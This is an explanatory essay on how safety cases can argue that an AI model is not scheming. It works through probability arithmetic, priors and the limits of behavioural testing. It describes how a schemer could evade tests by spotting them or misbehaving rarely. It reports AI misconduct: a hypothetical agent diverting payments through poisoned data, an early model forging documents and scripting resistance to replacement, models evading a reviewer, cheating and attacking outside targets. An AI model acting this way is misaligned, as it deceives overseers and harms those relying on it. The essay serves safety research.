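# How strong evidence against scheming in AI systems can be, and how the premises of a safety case combine

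## What must an argument that an AI is not scheming show?

An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that differ from the ones its developers intended. A scheming system would behave well whenever it expected to be checked, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for most other products. Companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to use. To decide well, they need an argument that the model isn't scheming, or that it couldn't do much damage if it were.

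Arguments that an AI is not scheming use a format from safety engineering and a little arithmetic from probability theory. They also depend on the meaning of "scheming", a word that not all researchers use in the same way.

### What counts as scheming

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a scheming system as misaligned, covert and strategic. Misaligned means that its objectives differ from those its developers intended. Covert means that it actively hides its objectives and abilities from its overseers, and acts on them when the risk of detection is low or the gain is worth the risk. Strategic means that it carries out plans with several steps instead of just reacting to its immediate situation.

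Their example is a hypothetical AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. It prepares training data for other models, including one that will turn invoices into spreadsheets. The agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet and replaces a small share of the payment addresses in the data with its own. It expects the wallet's credentials to stay in its logs, where a later copy of itself might find them. A business that uses the invoice model then sends some of its money to the agent's wallet. By contrast, a chatbot that openly threatens a user is misaligned but isn't scheming, because it hides nothing.

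*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word more narrowly. Its schemer is a model that understands how its developers are training it and aims to score well in training because this will help it, or other AIs, gain power later. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a robot from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The developers train the robot to go to place A, but its goal is to reach place B. Going to B during training would lead the training process to change that goal, so the robot goes to A until training ends and then heads for B.

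Balesni and colleagues deliberately dropped the link to training. They thought that a system could also start to scheme while in use, for example because of something in the material it was working on, and that developers would need largely the same countermeasures either way. This seems like the right choice for a safety argument, because poisoned data does a company much the same harm whenever the system acquired its goal.

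The choice of definition affects how to read probability estimates. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming, in his narrow sense, at about 25%, which he described as a gut estimate. It applies to a model that is goal-directed, aware of its own situation, somewhat better than humans, and trained with standard methods. The probability that the same model schemes in the broader sense should be at least as high.

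Some recent work loosens the definition further. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) count any behaviour that is both covert and misaligned as scheming, even if it is not strategic. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users of AI systems had posted on the social network X and found 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. That category also includes possible precursors, such as misaligned behaviour without concealment. The count is useful evidence that components of scheming occur outside the laboratory, but it is not an estimate of how likely a given model is to scheme in the three-part sense. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, also quotes the three-part definition and argues that the research lacks a strong theoretical framework.

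### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Britain first formally introduced the format for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers could adopt it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Besides listing the tests it ran or the good practices it followed, the developer has to explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable, and under which conditions of use.

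A cut-down safety case for the data-preparing agent might look like this:

- **Claim:** Using the agent inside the company for one year poses no unacceptable risk of poisoned training data.
- **Premise:** If the agent tried to poison the data, the company's checks would almost always stop it.
- **Evidence:** A team at the company made the agent attack on purpose, and about 0.75% of the attacks succeeded.
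- **Premise:** A real schemer would do no better than the agent did in those trials.

Balesni and colleagues made up the figure to illustrate the method. A premise is a claim that has to be true for the argument to work. The last premise on the list has no evidence supporting it, and a reader of a less orderly document could easily miss that the argument depends on it. Steps of reasoning count as premises too. For example, if the company then concludes that the agent is safe altogether, it assumes that nobody has overlooked another way the agent could do harm.

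How much risk is acceptable remains unsettled. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues use a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, mention a 0.1% probability of a catastrophe over the whole period of use. The two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand, though they don't measure quite the same thing. Safety cases also have critics in the industries that already use them, who say the format creates false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works.

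### Three probabilities to push down

Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

The upright bar means "given that". The formula multiplies together the probabilities that the system can scheme, that it does scheme if it can, and that unacceptable harm follows if it does. The formula is mathematically exact, because a system can't do harm by scheming unless it schemes, and it can't scheme unless it has the ability. But Balesni and colleagues offer it as a way to organise one's thinking, and they expect that any numbers current methods supply for it would be badly calibrated.

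Suppose that the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05. The risk is then 0.009, or 0.9%. Dividing any one of them by ten divides the risk by ten. A developer can therefore make a perfectly good safety case without showing that its model isn't scheming, as long as it can show that one of the other two probabilities is tiny. Each kind of argument goes after a particular factor:

| Argument | What the developer claims | Factor it lowers | Role for Balesni and colleagues |
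|---|---|---|---|
| Inability (to scheme) | The model can't reason well enough about its situation to scheme | P(can scheme) | Core |
| Inability (to do harm) | The model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, even with no safeguards | P(unacceptable outcome \| will scheme) | Core |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent severe harm even if the model schemed | P(unacceptable outcome \| will scheme) | Core |
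| Alignment | The model won't scheme even if it could | P(will scheme \| can scheme) | Supporting only |

Experimenters have begun to measure ability and inclination separately. *SchemeArena* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, varies the hints an agent receives so that testers can see whether it schemes of its own accord and whether it can scheme when instructed to.

The hypothetical data-preparing agent is an example of how the arguments fit together. The agent does well on tests of scheming reasoning, so the developer can't claim that it is unable to scheme. When the developer simulates the job without safeguards and tells the agent to carry out the wallet attack, it succeeds about half the time, so the developer can't claim that it is unable to do harm either. Automated monitors and human reviewers then reduce the success rate to 0.75%. If the developer sets the other two factors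 to 1, the worst case, the total risk is 0.75%, which the imaginary judge accepts.

A judge who held the developer to the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention would not accept 0.75%. To get down to 0.1%, the developer would have to show that the probability of the agent scheming is below about 13%, which requires an alignment argument (Clymer and colleagues call this a trustworthiness argument). Balesni and colleagues include one in their example, in which the agent behaves well in 99.9% of a thousand tempting situations that the testers staged. But they say that a safety case can't currently rest mainly on such evidence, because researchers don't agree on how to make a strong alignment argument, or on whether anyone can.

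Inability and control arguments both depend partly on the model's abilities staying below some level. Clymer and colleagues expect that as AI systems grow more powerful, developers will rely first on inability, then on control, and then on trustworthiness. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which is about AI systems that might manipulate their developers' staff, predicts that inability and control arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. If so, safety cases will at some point have to rest mainly on trustworthiness arguments, which currently play only a supporting part.

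### How evidence changes the probability

To see how much support an alignment argument can give, one needs a way to measure evidence. The prior is the probability of scheming before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects them. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the model is not scheming than if it is. (Many authors call it a Bayes factor.)

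Take a test that 90% of non-schemers would pass and 30% of schemers would pass. A pass is three times as probable from a non-schemer, so its likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the odds are those of "not scheming" against "scheming". With Carlsmith's 25% as the prior, just for the sake of the arithmetic, the prior odds are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. After a pass they are 9 to 1, so the probability of scheming has fallen from 25% to 10%.

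Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models, 250 are schemers and 750 are not. Of these, 75 schemers and 675 non-schemers pass, so one in ten of the 750 models that pass is a schemer.

Failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it. Only 10% of non-schemers fail, against 70% of schemers, so a fail has a likelihood ratio of 1/7. It moves the odds against scheming from 3 to 1 to 3 to 7, which raises the probability of scheming to 70%. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* makes a similar point about real tests. It argues that searching for bad behaviour could plausibly produce strong evidence that a model is scheming, but that very strong evidence that it isn't would be much harder to get. A pass on this test has a likelihood ratio of 3, well short of the 20 or so that Redwood Research asks for in its own worked example.

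Even so, a ratio of 3 can matter when good safeguards are also in place. Suppose again that the agent is able to scheme and that 0.75% of its attacks would succeed. With a 25% probability of scheming, the risk is 0.25 × 0.75%, or about 0.19%. After the agent passes the test, the probability of scheming falls to 10% and the risk to 0.10 × 0.75%, or 0.075%, which is under the 0.1% line. So a modest test changes the decision, provided that the 30% is right.

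### Why scheming is not like an ordinary defect

The problem is the 30%, the share of schemers that would pass. In most engineering, the corresponding number is a property of the test. An ultrasound scan finds a certain share of the cracks in aircraft wings, and engineers can measure that share by scanning wings with known cracks. As Carlsmith remarks, planes aren't trying to deceive anyone about when they will crash. A scheming model, though, may work out what the testers want to see and give it to them, so the share of schemers that pass depends partly on what the schemers do.

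Testing an AI system in a wider range of situations can reveal more of the flaws that the system isn't hiding. Carlsmith describes a model whose developers reward it for collecting gold coins. Coins are the only gold things around during training, and the model ends up wanting gold things in general. A tester can expose that flaw by putting the model somewhere with plenty of gold cupcakes and few coins, where it will go for the cupcakes. A schemer in the same test would collect coins, because it knows that its developers want coins and suspects that they are watching. Adding more tests doesn't help much if the schemer recognises them too.

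For the same reason, the 99.9% in the data-preparing example is weaker evidence than it sounds. It measures how often the agent behaved well, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often a schemer would have behaved well in the same thousand situations. If a schemer would usually have noticed that the situations were staged, it would also have scored about 99.9%, and the ratio would be close to 1. Balesni and colleagues recognise this problem, and their example includes a check on the model's internal workings for signs that it is faking good behaviour. Whether the 99.9% is evidence against scheming then depends on how often that check would catch a real schemer. Nobody can measure that rate the way engineers measure a crack detector's without a supply of known schemers to test it on.

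## How strong would the evidence have to be?

Nobody can yet measure what fraction of schemers would pass a given test, but it is easy to calculate how small that fraction would have to be for a pass to be strong enough evidence. The calculation uses the prior probability of scheming and a target, which is the highest probability of scheming that the developer would accept after testing.

### The required ratio

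The calculation is easier here if we reverse the odds and write them as scheming against not scheming, so a 20% probability of scheming means odds of 20 to 80, or 1/4. To update on evidence, we then divide these odds by its likelihood ratio.

The strength of evidence that the developer needs is therefore:

required likelihood ratio = prior odds / target odds

With a prior of 20% and a target of 1%, the prior odds are 1/4 and the target odds are 1/99. The required ratio is 99/4, or about 25.

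| Prior | Prior odds of scheming | Ratio needed to reach 1% | Ratio needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 99 | 999 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 33 | 333 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 25 | 250 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 5 | 53 |

A target ten times stricter requires evidence about ten times as strong. The prior matters just as much, since someone who starts at a 50% probability of scheming needs evidence 19 times as strong as someone who starts at 5% does.

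A high ratio leaves very little room for schemers to slip through. Even if every non-schemer passes a test, a pass can only have a ratio of 250 if at most one schemer in 250 passes too. To demonstrate a rate that low by experiment, a developer would have to try the test on about 750 known schemers and catch every one. (By a statistical rule of thumb, a run of n trials without a miss shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/n.)

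Doubts about the method also limit the ratio. Redwood Research imagines a technique that has a 90% chance of giving the right answer about a model. Its ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is too low for every target in the table except lowering a prior of 5% to 1%. A ratio of 25 requires 96% confidence in the technique, and a ratio of 250 requires 99.6%. So a developer can't rely on a technique that could plausibly fail. Redwood Research guesses that behavioural testing could achieve a ratio of 2, but that 10 would be really hard. A ratio of 2 only lowers a prior of 20% to 11%.

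### A worked example

Redwood Research's main example also starts from a prior of 20%. The developer wants a procedure that blocks 95% of scheming models and only 10% of non-scheming ones. Redwood Research says this requires a ratio of about 20. The exact figure is 18, because 90% of non-scheming models pass and 5% of scheming models do (0.90/0.05).

Out of 1,000 models, 200 are schemers, and 10 of those pass. Of the other 800, 720 pass. Redwood Research describes this as a 1% chance of deploying a scheming model, which is the 10 schemers that pass out of all 1,000 models. But a developer whose model has passed can rule out the 270 blocked models, so the probability that its model is scheming is 10 out of 730, or 1.4%. Getting this down to 1% would take the ratio of 25 from the table, so only 3.6% of schemers could pass instead of 5%.

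The difference between 1% and 1.4% is small, but the two quantities can differ far more. Suppose a developer tests nothing and scraps 95% of its models at random. The chance that a given model is scheming and also gets deployed is again 1% (20% × 5%), but each deployed model still has a 20% chance of being a schemer. A safety case concerns a particular model that people are about to use, so it needs the probability for a deployed model. The 1% figure is more useful for comparing release procedures in advance.

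Of the 270 models that the procedure blocks, 80 are not scheming, and a stricter procedure would usually block more models that are not scheming. Any developer that pays to train a model and then can't use it will be tempted to loosen the procedure.

### Where the prior comes from

A prior for scheming has to come mostly from arguments about what training tends to produce, because there is no record of past schemers like the record insurers have of house fires.

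Carlsmith's 25% rests largely on a counting argument. Training adjusts a model towards whatever behaviour earns a high score. A model with almost any long-term goal might score well if it reasons that doing so will help it gain power later. The goals that would make a model score well without scheming are much more specific. If developers know only that a model scores well, scheming deserves a fair amount of probability because so many goals lead to it. Carlsmith calls his version "hazy" because he doesn't set the probability in proportion to an actual count.

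He also gives reasons to worry less. Scheming might be a bad strategy, because training could keep changing the model's goal however well it behaves, or because the chance to gain power might come too late to be worth the wait. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, which might lower its score, in which case training would select against schemers. This selection can outweigh even a very large excess of scheming goals over non-scheming ones. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If a training step can halve the number of remaining scheming goals, then 100 such steps cancel that advantage, and a training run has many millions of steps.

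The 25% assumes that the model is goal-directed and aware of its situation. A developer that gives its model only a 50% chance of being both, and thinks it couldn't scheme without both, should start from 12.5%. Carlsmith also thinks the risk is higher for more powerful models and that training on shorter tasks might lower it, so one prior won't suit every model.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the counting argument altogether because the same reasoning leads to a conclusion known to be false. Neural networks trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition generalise to sums they haven't seen. But a network could get all 992 examples right while answering the almost 100 million other problems in any way at all, and nearly all of those ways are wrong. Counting them would therefore lead us to expect a network that memorises its examples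 and fails on everything else.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, any event gets a probability of 50% if the only outcomes listed are that it happens and that it doesn't. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less".

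A developer that agrees with Carlsmith needs evidence that cuts the odds of scheming by a factor of 333 to lower the probability from 25% to a target of 0.1%. Redwood Research expects no behavioural test to provide evidence that strong. A developer that agrees with Belrose and Pope already meets the target before running any tests.

Belrose and Pope's parody greatly weakens bare counting, but it doesn't justify 0.1%. A probability that low needs good reasons to expect no scheming, and refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it. They briefly offer some reasons, including that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. Scheming also differs from the addition case. As one critic argued in the comments on their essay, a model with almost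 any goal could solve every training problem correctly by scheming. A schemer would get new sums right as well, so we can't tell from how well networks generalise whether they are schemers.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position in between. It illustrates the problem with a puzzle about an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. If you draw a straight line across the circle at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the process, and the same goes for picking a goal at random. The author still thinks that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from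 how developers actually train models. This seems about right, and it means that the case for or against scheming should rest mostly on facts about training.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) starts from the example of DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 has a lot of knowledge about AI training, can plan, and sometimes cheats to get a better score. It therefore looks like the sort of model that might scheme, yet its written reasoning in ordinary training contains no trace of scheming. Part of the essay's explanation is that such models first learn from human text, which mostly doesn't depict people scheming while they work hard on maths problems. The later training that rewards correct answers adds very little information by comparison, and nearly all of it is about how to solve the problems.

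The author's estimate fell from about 25% to about 15%. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, and the ratio needed to reach 1% falls from 33 to 17. The 15% applies to the first AI systems that can make alignment research ten times faster, and it includes the effect of precautions developers might use. One commenter objected that an experimental OpenAI model reasons at great length about how its work will be scored. The author replied that those examples came from test environments with prompts that point towards scheming-related behaviour.

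Newer evidence about models in use is mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents on hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish or to look as if they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay published by Redwood Research, attributes much of the misbehaviour to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check, and describes the models as misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense".

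This should make anyone think it more likely that training produces goals developers didn't intend, and scheming requires such goals. The lack of visible power-seeking is some evidence against clumsy schemers, but much weaker evidence against patient ones, which wouldn't have acted yet.

People also disagree about how far staged experiments should change a prior. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic defends the company's study of blackmail by AI models, but stresses that the finding came from stress-testing and doesn't represent normal use. METR gave staged demonstrations of misalignment little weight. Someone who treats them as previews of real behaviour will start with a higher prior than someone who treats them as role-play, so the two will interpret the same test results differently.

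### Arguments from the training process

A developer can try to lower the prior it starts with by arguing that its way of training models is unlikely to produce schemers. Balesni and colleagues describe a general method for supporting this argument. Researchers guess which properties of training might lead to scheming, such as rewarding a model for results over a long period. They train models with and without each property, in a setting where signs of scheming are easy to see. The developer then trains its real model without the properties that produced those signs.

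This method is attractive because some of the evidence can come from models that are too weak to fake their behaviour. Carlsmith suggests training models that don't yet understand their situation on tasks of different lengths, and checking whether their goals start to extend beyond the task they are given. These models can't tell that researchers are studying them, so their behaviour is better evidence of their goals than a possible schemer's would be.

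The discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay includes a small example of a change in training that fixed a model's goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a model to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the model learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin around in a couple of per cent of the training games solved the problem. That model was far too simple to scheme, though, and the argument from training works only if such results carry over to models that could.

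Balesni and colleagues list three assumptions behind the argument:

- The researchers have looked at a large fraction of the properties of training that could plausibly lead to scheming.
- If a property produced no signs of scheming in the experiments, a model trained with it probably won't scheme.
- A property that is harmless where scheming is easy to see is also less likely to cause scheming in the real training run.

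All three are hard to establish, and choosing the signs is also a problem. Balesni and colleagues mention that cheating to get a high score might turn out to be one. If so, the developers of many current models would struggle to make the argument, given what METR found. But DeepSeek R1 cheats without any visible scheming, so cheating may be a poor sign.

An argument that scheming is unlikely can be useful even if its assumptions are doubtful. Suppose that the probability of scheming would be 1% if all the assumptions held, and would stay at 20% if any of them failed. A developer that is 50% confident in the assumptions should have a prior of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. To reach 1%, it then needs a likelihood ratio of about 12 from its tests instead of 25. With 90% confidence, the prior is 2.9% and the required ratio is about 3, which might be achievable. But the 10% doubt contributes two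 percentage points to that prior, and better experiments can remove them only by removing the doubt.

Evidence used to set the prior can't be counted again later. If a developer lowers its prior probability of scheming because its earlier models behaved well, it shouldn't present the same good behaviour as a test result in the safety case.

### How low is low enough

The target depends on what is at stake. Suppose that using a non-scheming model brings a certain benefit, and that using a scheming one brings an expected loss 100 times as large. Using the model is then worthwhile on average only if the odds of scheming are below 1 to 100. From a prior of 20%, that takes a ratio of 25. If the loss is 1,000 times as large as the benefit, the required ratio is 250. In general:

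required likelihood ratio = prior odds × (expected loss from a schemer / benefit from a non-schemer)

The expected loss already accounts for safeguards. If they make a schemer ten times less likely to succeed, the evidence against scheming can be ten times weaker.

A developer can also start from a limit on the total risk and divide it by the probability that a schemer would do the harm, which gives the highest acceptable probability of scheming. Since 0.75% of the data-preparing agent's attacks succeed, Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% limit allows a 13% probability of scheming. With a prior of 20%, the evidence then needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Under Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million, it needs a ratio of about 19,000. The two limits cover different periods and harms, and poisoned invoices are much less serious than a thousand deaths. Still, no known test would satisfy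 the stricter limit, while a developer hardly needs a test to meet the looser one.

There is no agreed threshold for acceptable risk from AI scheming, partly because the possible harms differ enormously. Balesni and colleagues' examples of unacceptable outcomes range from an AI system that significantly delays safety research to one that develops a new pathogen, and it would be strange to tolerate the same probability for both. The benefits of a new model also go largely to its developer and customers, while a catastrophe would affect everyone. A developer and a member of the public could therefore want different targets even if they agreed on every probability.

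Even with a limit on each model's chance of scheming, the overall risk also depends on how many models there are. If ten models each have an independent 1.4% chance of scheming, there is a 13% chance that at least one is a schemer.

It is also unclear how anyone would check that a developer had met a threshold. Balesni and colleagues leave open how much evidence each assumption in a safety case needs. Redwood Research thinks developers would find it extremely hard to commit in advance to a suitably cautious rule for interpreting test results, because the results will be messy and developers will want to see them before deciding. A company could announce a target of 1% and still be the only judge of whether its evidence amounts to a ratio of 25 or 2.

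## Why is passing behavioural tests weak evidence?

Behavioural testing means searching for situations in which a model acts badly, and judging the model by what it does in them. People or other AI models can write the situations, or an automated search can look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour. If nothing alarming turns up, the developer would like to conclude that the model isn't scheming.

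Redwood Research guesses that such testing could give a likelihood ratio of 2, but is unlikely to give one of 10, because a capable schemer might evade it. The schemer could behave well unless it was convinced the situation was real, or it could misbehave so rarely that testers would probably never see it. Redwood Research thinks a schemer could plausibly come up with either strategy and stick to it, and would then look about as innocent as a model that isn't scheming. Nobody knows whether schemers would do this, but the possibility is enough to make passing the tests weak evidence.

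### A ceiling that more tests can't raise

Let u be the probability that a scheming model can defeat the whole method, in which case it passes every test. A schemer then passes with a probability of at least u. A model that isn't scheming can't pass more than 100% of the time, so:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/u

With u = 0.1, the ratio can't exceed 10, however many tests the developer runs.

For example, suppose that schemers that can't defeat the method have a 50% chance of failing each test, independently of the other tests, and that non-schemers always pass. After n tests, the share of schemers that have passed all of them is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5<sup>n</sup>.

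| Tests passed | Share of schemers that pass them all | Likelihood ratio | Probability of scheming (prior 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.8 | 12% |
| 3 | 21% | 4.7 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 13% | 7.8 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 9.9 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 10.0 | 2.4% |

The first few tests are well worth running. After ten, though, about 99% of the remaining schemers are undetectable by any test of this kind, so the next ninety tests would catch almost none of them.

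If non-schemers always pass, a ratio of 2 means that a schemer has an even chance of passing the whole testing programme. Any value of u is made up, but a developer that leaves u out of its argument has in effect set it to zero, which is a much stronger claim. To reach a ratio of 25, the developer needs u to be 4% or less. Showing that would take evidence about schemers themselves, especially about whether they can tell a test from real use, rather than more tests of the same kind.

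### Bad behaviour too rare to find

A schemer that can't recognise tests might still pass them by acting badly very rarely. Redwood Research expects that developers can't afford to test a model on as many inputs as it will receive in use, but could perhaps afford 0.1% as many. For a model that will receive a million inputs in use, that means 1,000 tests.

Suppose a scheming model acts badly once in 10,000 opportunities. The probability that it passes all of 1,000 tests is 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90%. If non-schemers always pass, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.90, or about 1.1, which lowers a 20% prior probability of scheming to only 18%. Over a million uses, the same model would act badly 100 times on average.

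A schemer could pass the tests even more reliably by acting less often. If it acts once in 200,000 opportunities, it has a 99.5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests and still has a 99.3% chance of acting at least once in a million uses.

The strategy fails when real opportunities are scarce. Suppose the model will get only ten chances to cause a disaster and wants at least a 50% probability of taking one. It then has to act on each chance with about 7% probability, and if it can't tell tests from real chances, it will almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests. Passing the tests is therefore stronger evidence if the developer limits how often the model could do serious damage. Redwood Research suggests that safeguards during use are often a better way to exploit this scarcity than testing.

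### What a clean record shows

If a model passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This rule of thumb, called the rule of three, holds because a model that fails each test with probability p passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

After 1,000 tests with no failures, a model's failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which would still allow up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. A developer would need about three million tests with no failures to show that the model fails less than once in a million uses.

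The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet. A schemer that recognises every test could pass three million of them and then misbehave at the first real opportunity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes an unusually large test of this kind. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding tool, Codex, and had Astra redo the last step of each one in a simulated workspace. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 for actions that looked like part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at level 3 and none at level 4.

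By the rule of three, the rate of level 4 behaviour in such tasks is below about 1 in 18,000, so ten million tasks could still include up to about 550 cases. This bound holds only if the monitor would have noticed every case and Astra behaves in the simulation as it does in real work. In a revision six days after publication, OpenAI stressed that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

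### When a test does find something

A behavioural test can give much stronger evidence that a model is scheming than that it isn't. Suppose testers give models an apparent chance to escape, and 5% of schemers take a series of carefully chosen steps to get out and then lie about it, while only one in 10,000 non-schemers does anything similar. Schemers are then 500 times as likely as non-schemers to behave this way, so seeing a model do it raises the probability that it is scheming from 20% to over 99%. If the model doesn't do it, the likelihood ratio in favour of its not scheming is only 0.9999/0.95, or 1.05, and the probability of scheming falls from 20% to 19%.

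The strength of incriminating evidence has no limit like 1/u, because a model that isn't scheming may have almost no reason to produce it. Most bad results are less clear, though, because models make inexplicable mistakes. If a model writes code with an obvious security hole, it is hard to know whether the hole was deliberate.

Searching harder for bad behaviour can make finding it weaker evidence of scheming. Redwood Research points out that an automated search will probably find inputs that make almost any current model behave badly. If a thorough search finds bad behaviour in 95% of schemers and 80% of non-schemers, finding it raises the probability of scheming from 20% to only 23%. A developer would also have to know the rate for non-schemers, and nobody knows how much suspicious behaviour to expect from a given model if it isn't scheming.

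Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, ran into this difficulty with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model forged legal documents and wrote a script meant to keep restoring its preferred policy after its replacement. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release that version, but in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025), it was still unsure whether this advice had been too cautious.

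Many of the tests included an instruction to pursue a goal at all costs, which was one reason for doubt. If one model schemes in 70% of such tests and another in 30%, the first could be better at scheming or more willing to do it. The scenarios were also simple, so it was unclear what the results implied for real use.

Apparent scheming could be an attempt to please the testers. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that some models misbehave because they sense that safety researchers would find it interesting. They examined a model's internal features related to ratings, being caught and protecting its goals while it processed responses that other researchers had collected as examples of faked good behaviour. The features related to ratings differed most between the monitored and unmonitored conditions. They concluded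 that current methods can't distinguish this kind of sycophancy from scheming. As they acknowledge, though, their argument assumes that a schemer always behaves well when it detects a test, and a sophisticated schemer might not.

A model may also misbehave because it thinks its environment isn't real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated.

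If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the result is weak evidence about how it would behave in real use. But a model that is harmful only when it believes it is in a simulation is still unsafe if it can mistake the real world for one. AISI noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing things they weren't permitted to do.

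*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study that followed a security incident at AISI, distinguishes two opposite effects. A model can behave worse than it would in real use if it believes the setting is simulated, and better if it recognises a test of its alignment. A developer that sees a 5% rate of bad behaviour in tests may therefore not know whether the rate in real use is higher or lower.

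### Training on the tests

Developers have good reasons to train their models on situations like the ones in their tests. For example, this training can make a model better at resisting users who try to trick it into helping with something harmful. But Redwood Research warns that it might also teach a scheming model to tell artificial situations from real ones, or to be more careful in any situation that looks artificial.

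Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models are schemers and that half of the schemers fail a test. The developer retrains the 100 that failed until they pass. This stops 60 of them scheming, while the other 40 only learn to behave well on tests. All 1,000 models now pass, and 140 of them, or 14%, are schemers. If the developer had scrapped the models that failed, the proportion would have been lower, at 100 out of 900, or 11%. After the retraining, a pass is no evidence that a model isn't a schemer, because every model passes.

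The best remedy is to keep some tests out of training. OpenAI built one of its tests after Astra had finished training, to check what the model does when an automatic reviewer blocks one of its actions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the reviewer in 5% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

Another test gave models hacking problems that were extremely hard or impossible, along with a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this bait in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never attacked it. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to target this test, although its training does penalise cheating on other tasks.

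These results make it unlikely that Astra merely memorised the right answers. They are weaker evidence against Astra being a schemer that has learned what tests look like in general.

### Do models know when they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting on it. Researchers can easily count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but the value of a test depends on whether a scheming model recognises it and changes its behaviour as a result.

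Models have some ability to recognise tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models scored well above chance.

A model can recognise a test from mundane clues. In one of Apollo Research's tests, a model could copy what were supposedly its own files to another server. The files were originally far too small to contain an AI model, and most leading models checked their sizes and concluded that the scenario was implausible. Others noticed impossible dates. Apollo Research fixed these mistakes but expected more capable models to keep finding new ones. At that point, fewer than 1% of the runs it checked contained written reasoning in which a model realised it was being tested and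 took this into account.

By September 2026, the figures were much higher. When Apollo Research tested Astra at two reasoning settings, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the lower setting and in 50.6% when set to reason for as long as possible. GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7% of samples at the lower setting. The tests and measures differ from those of 2025, so the figures can't be compared precisely across the two years.

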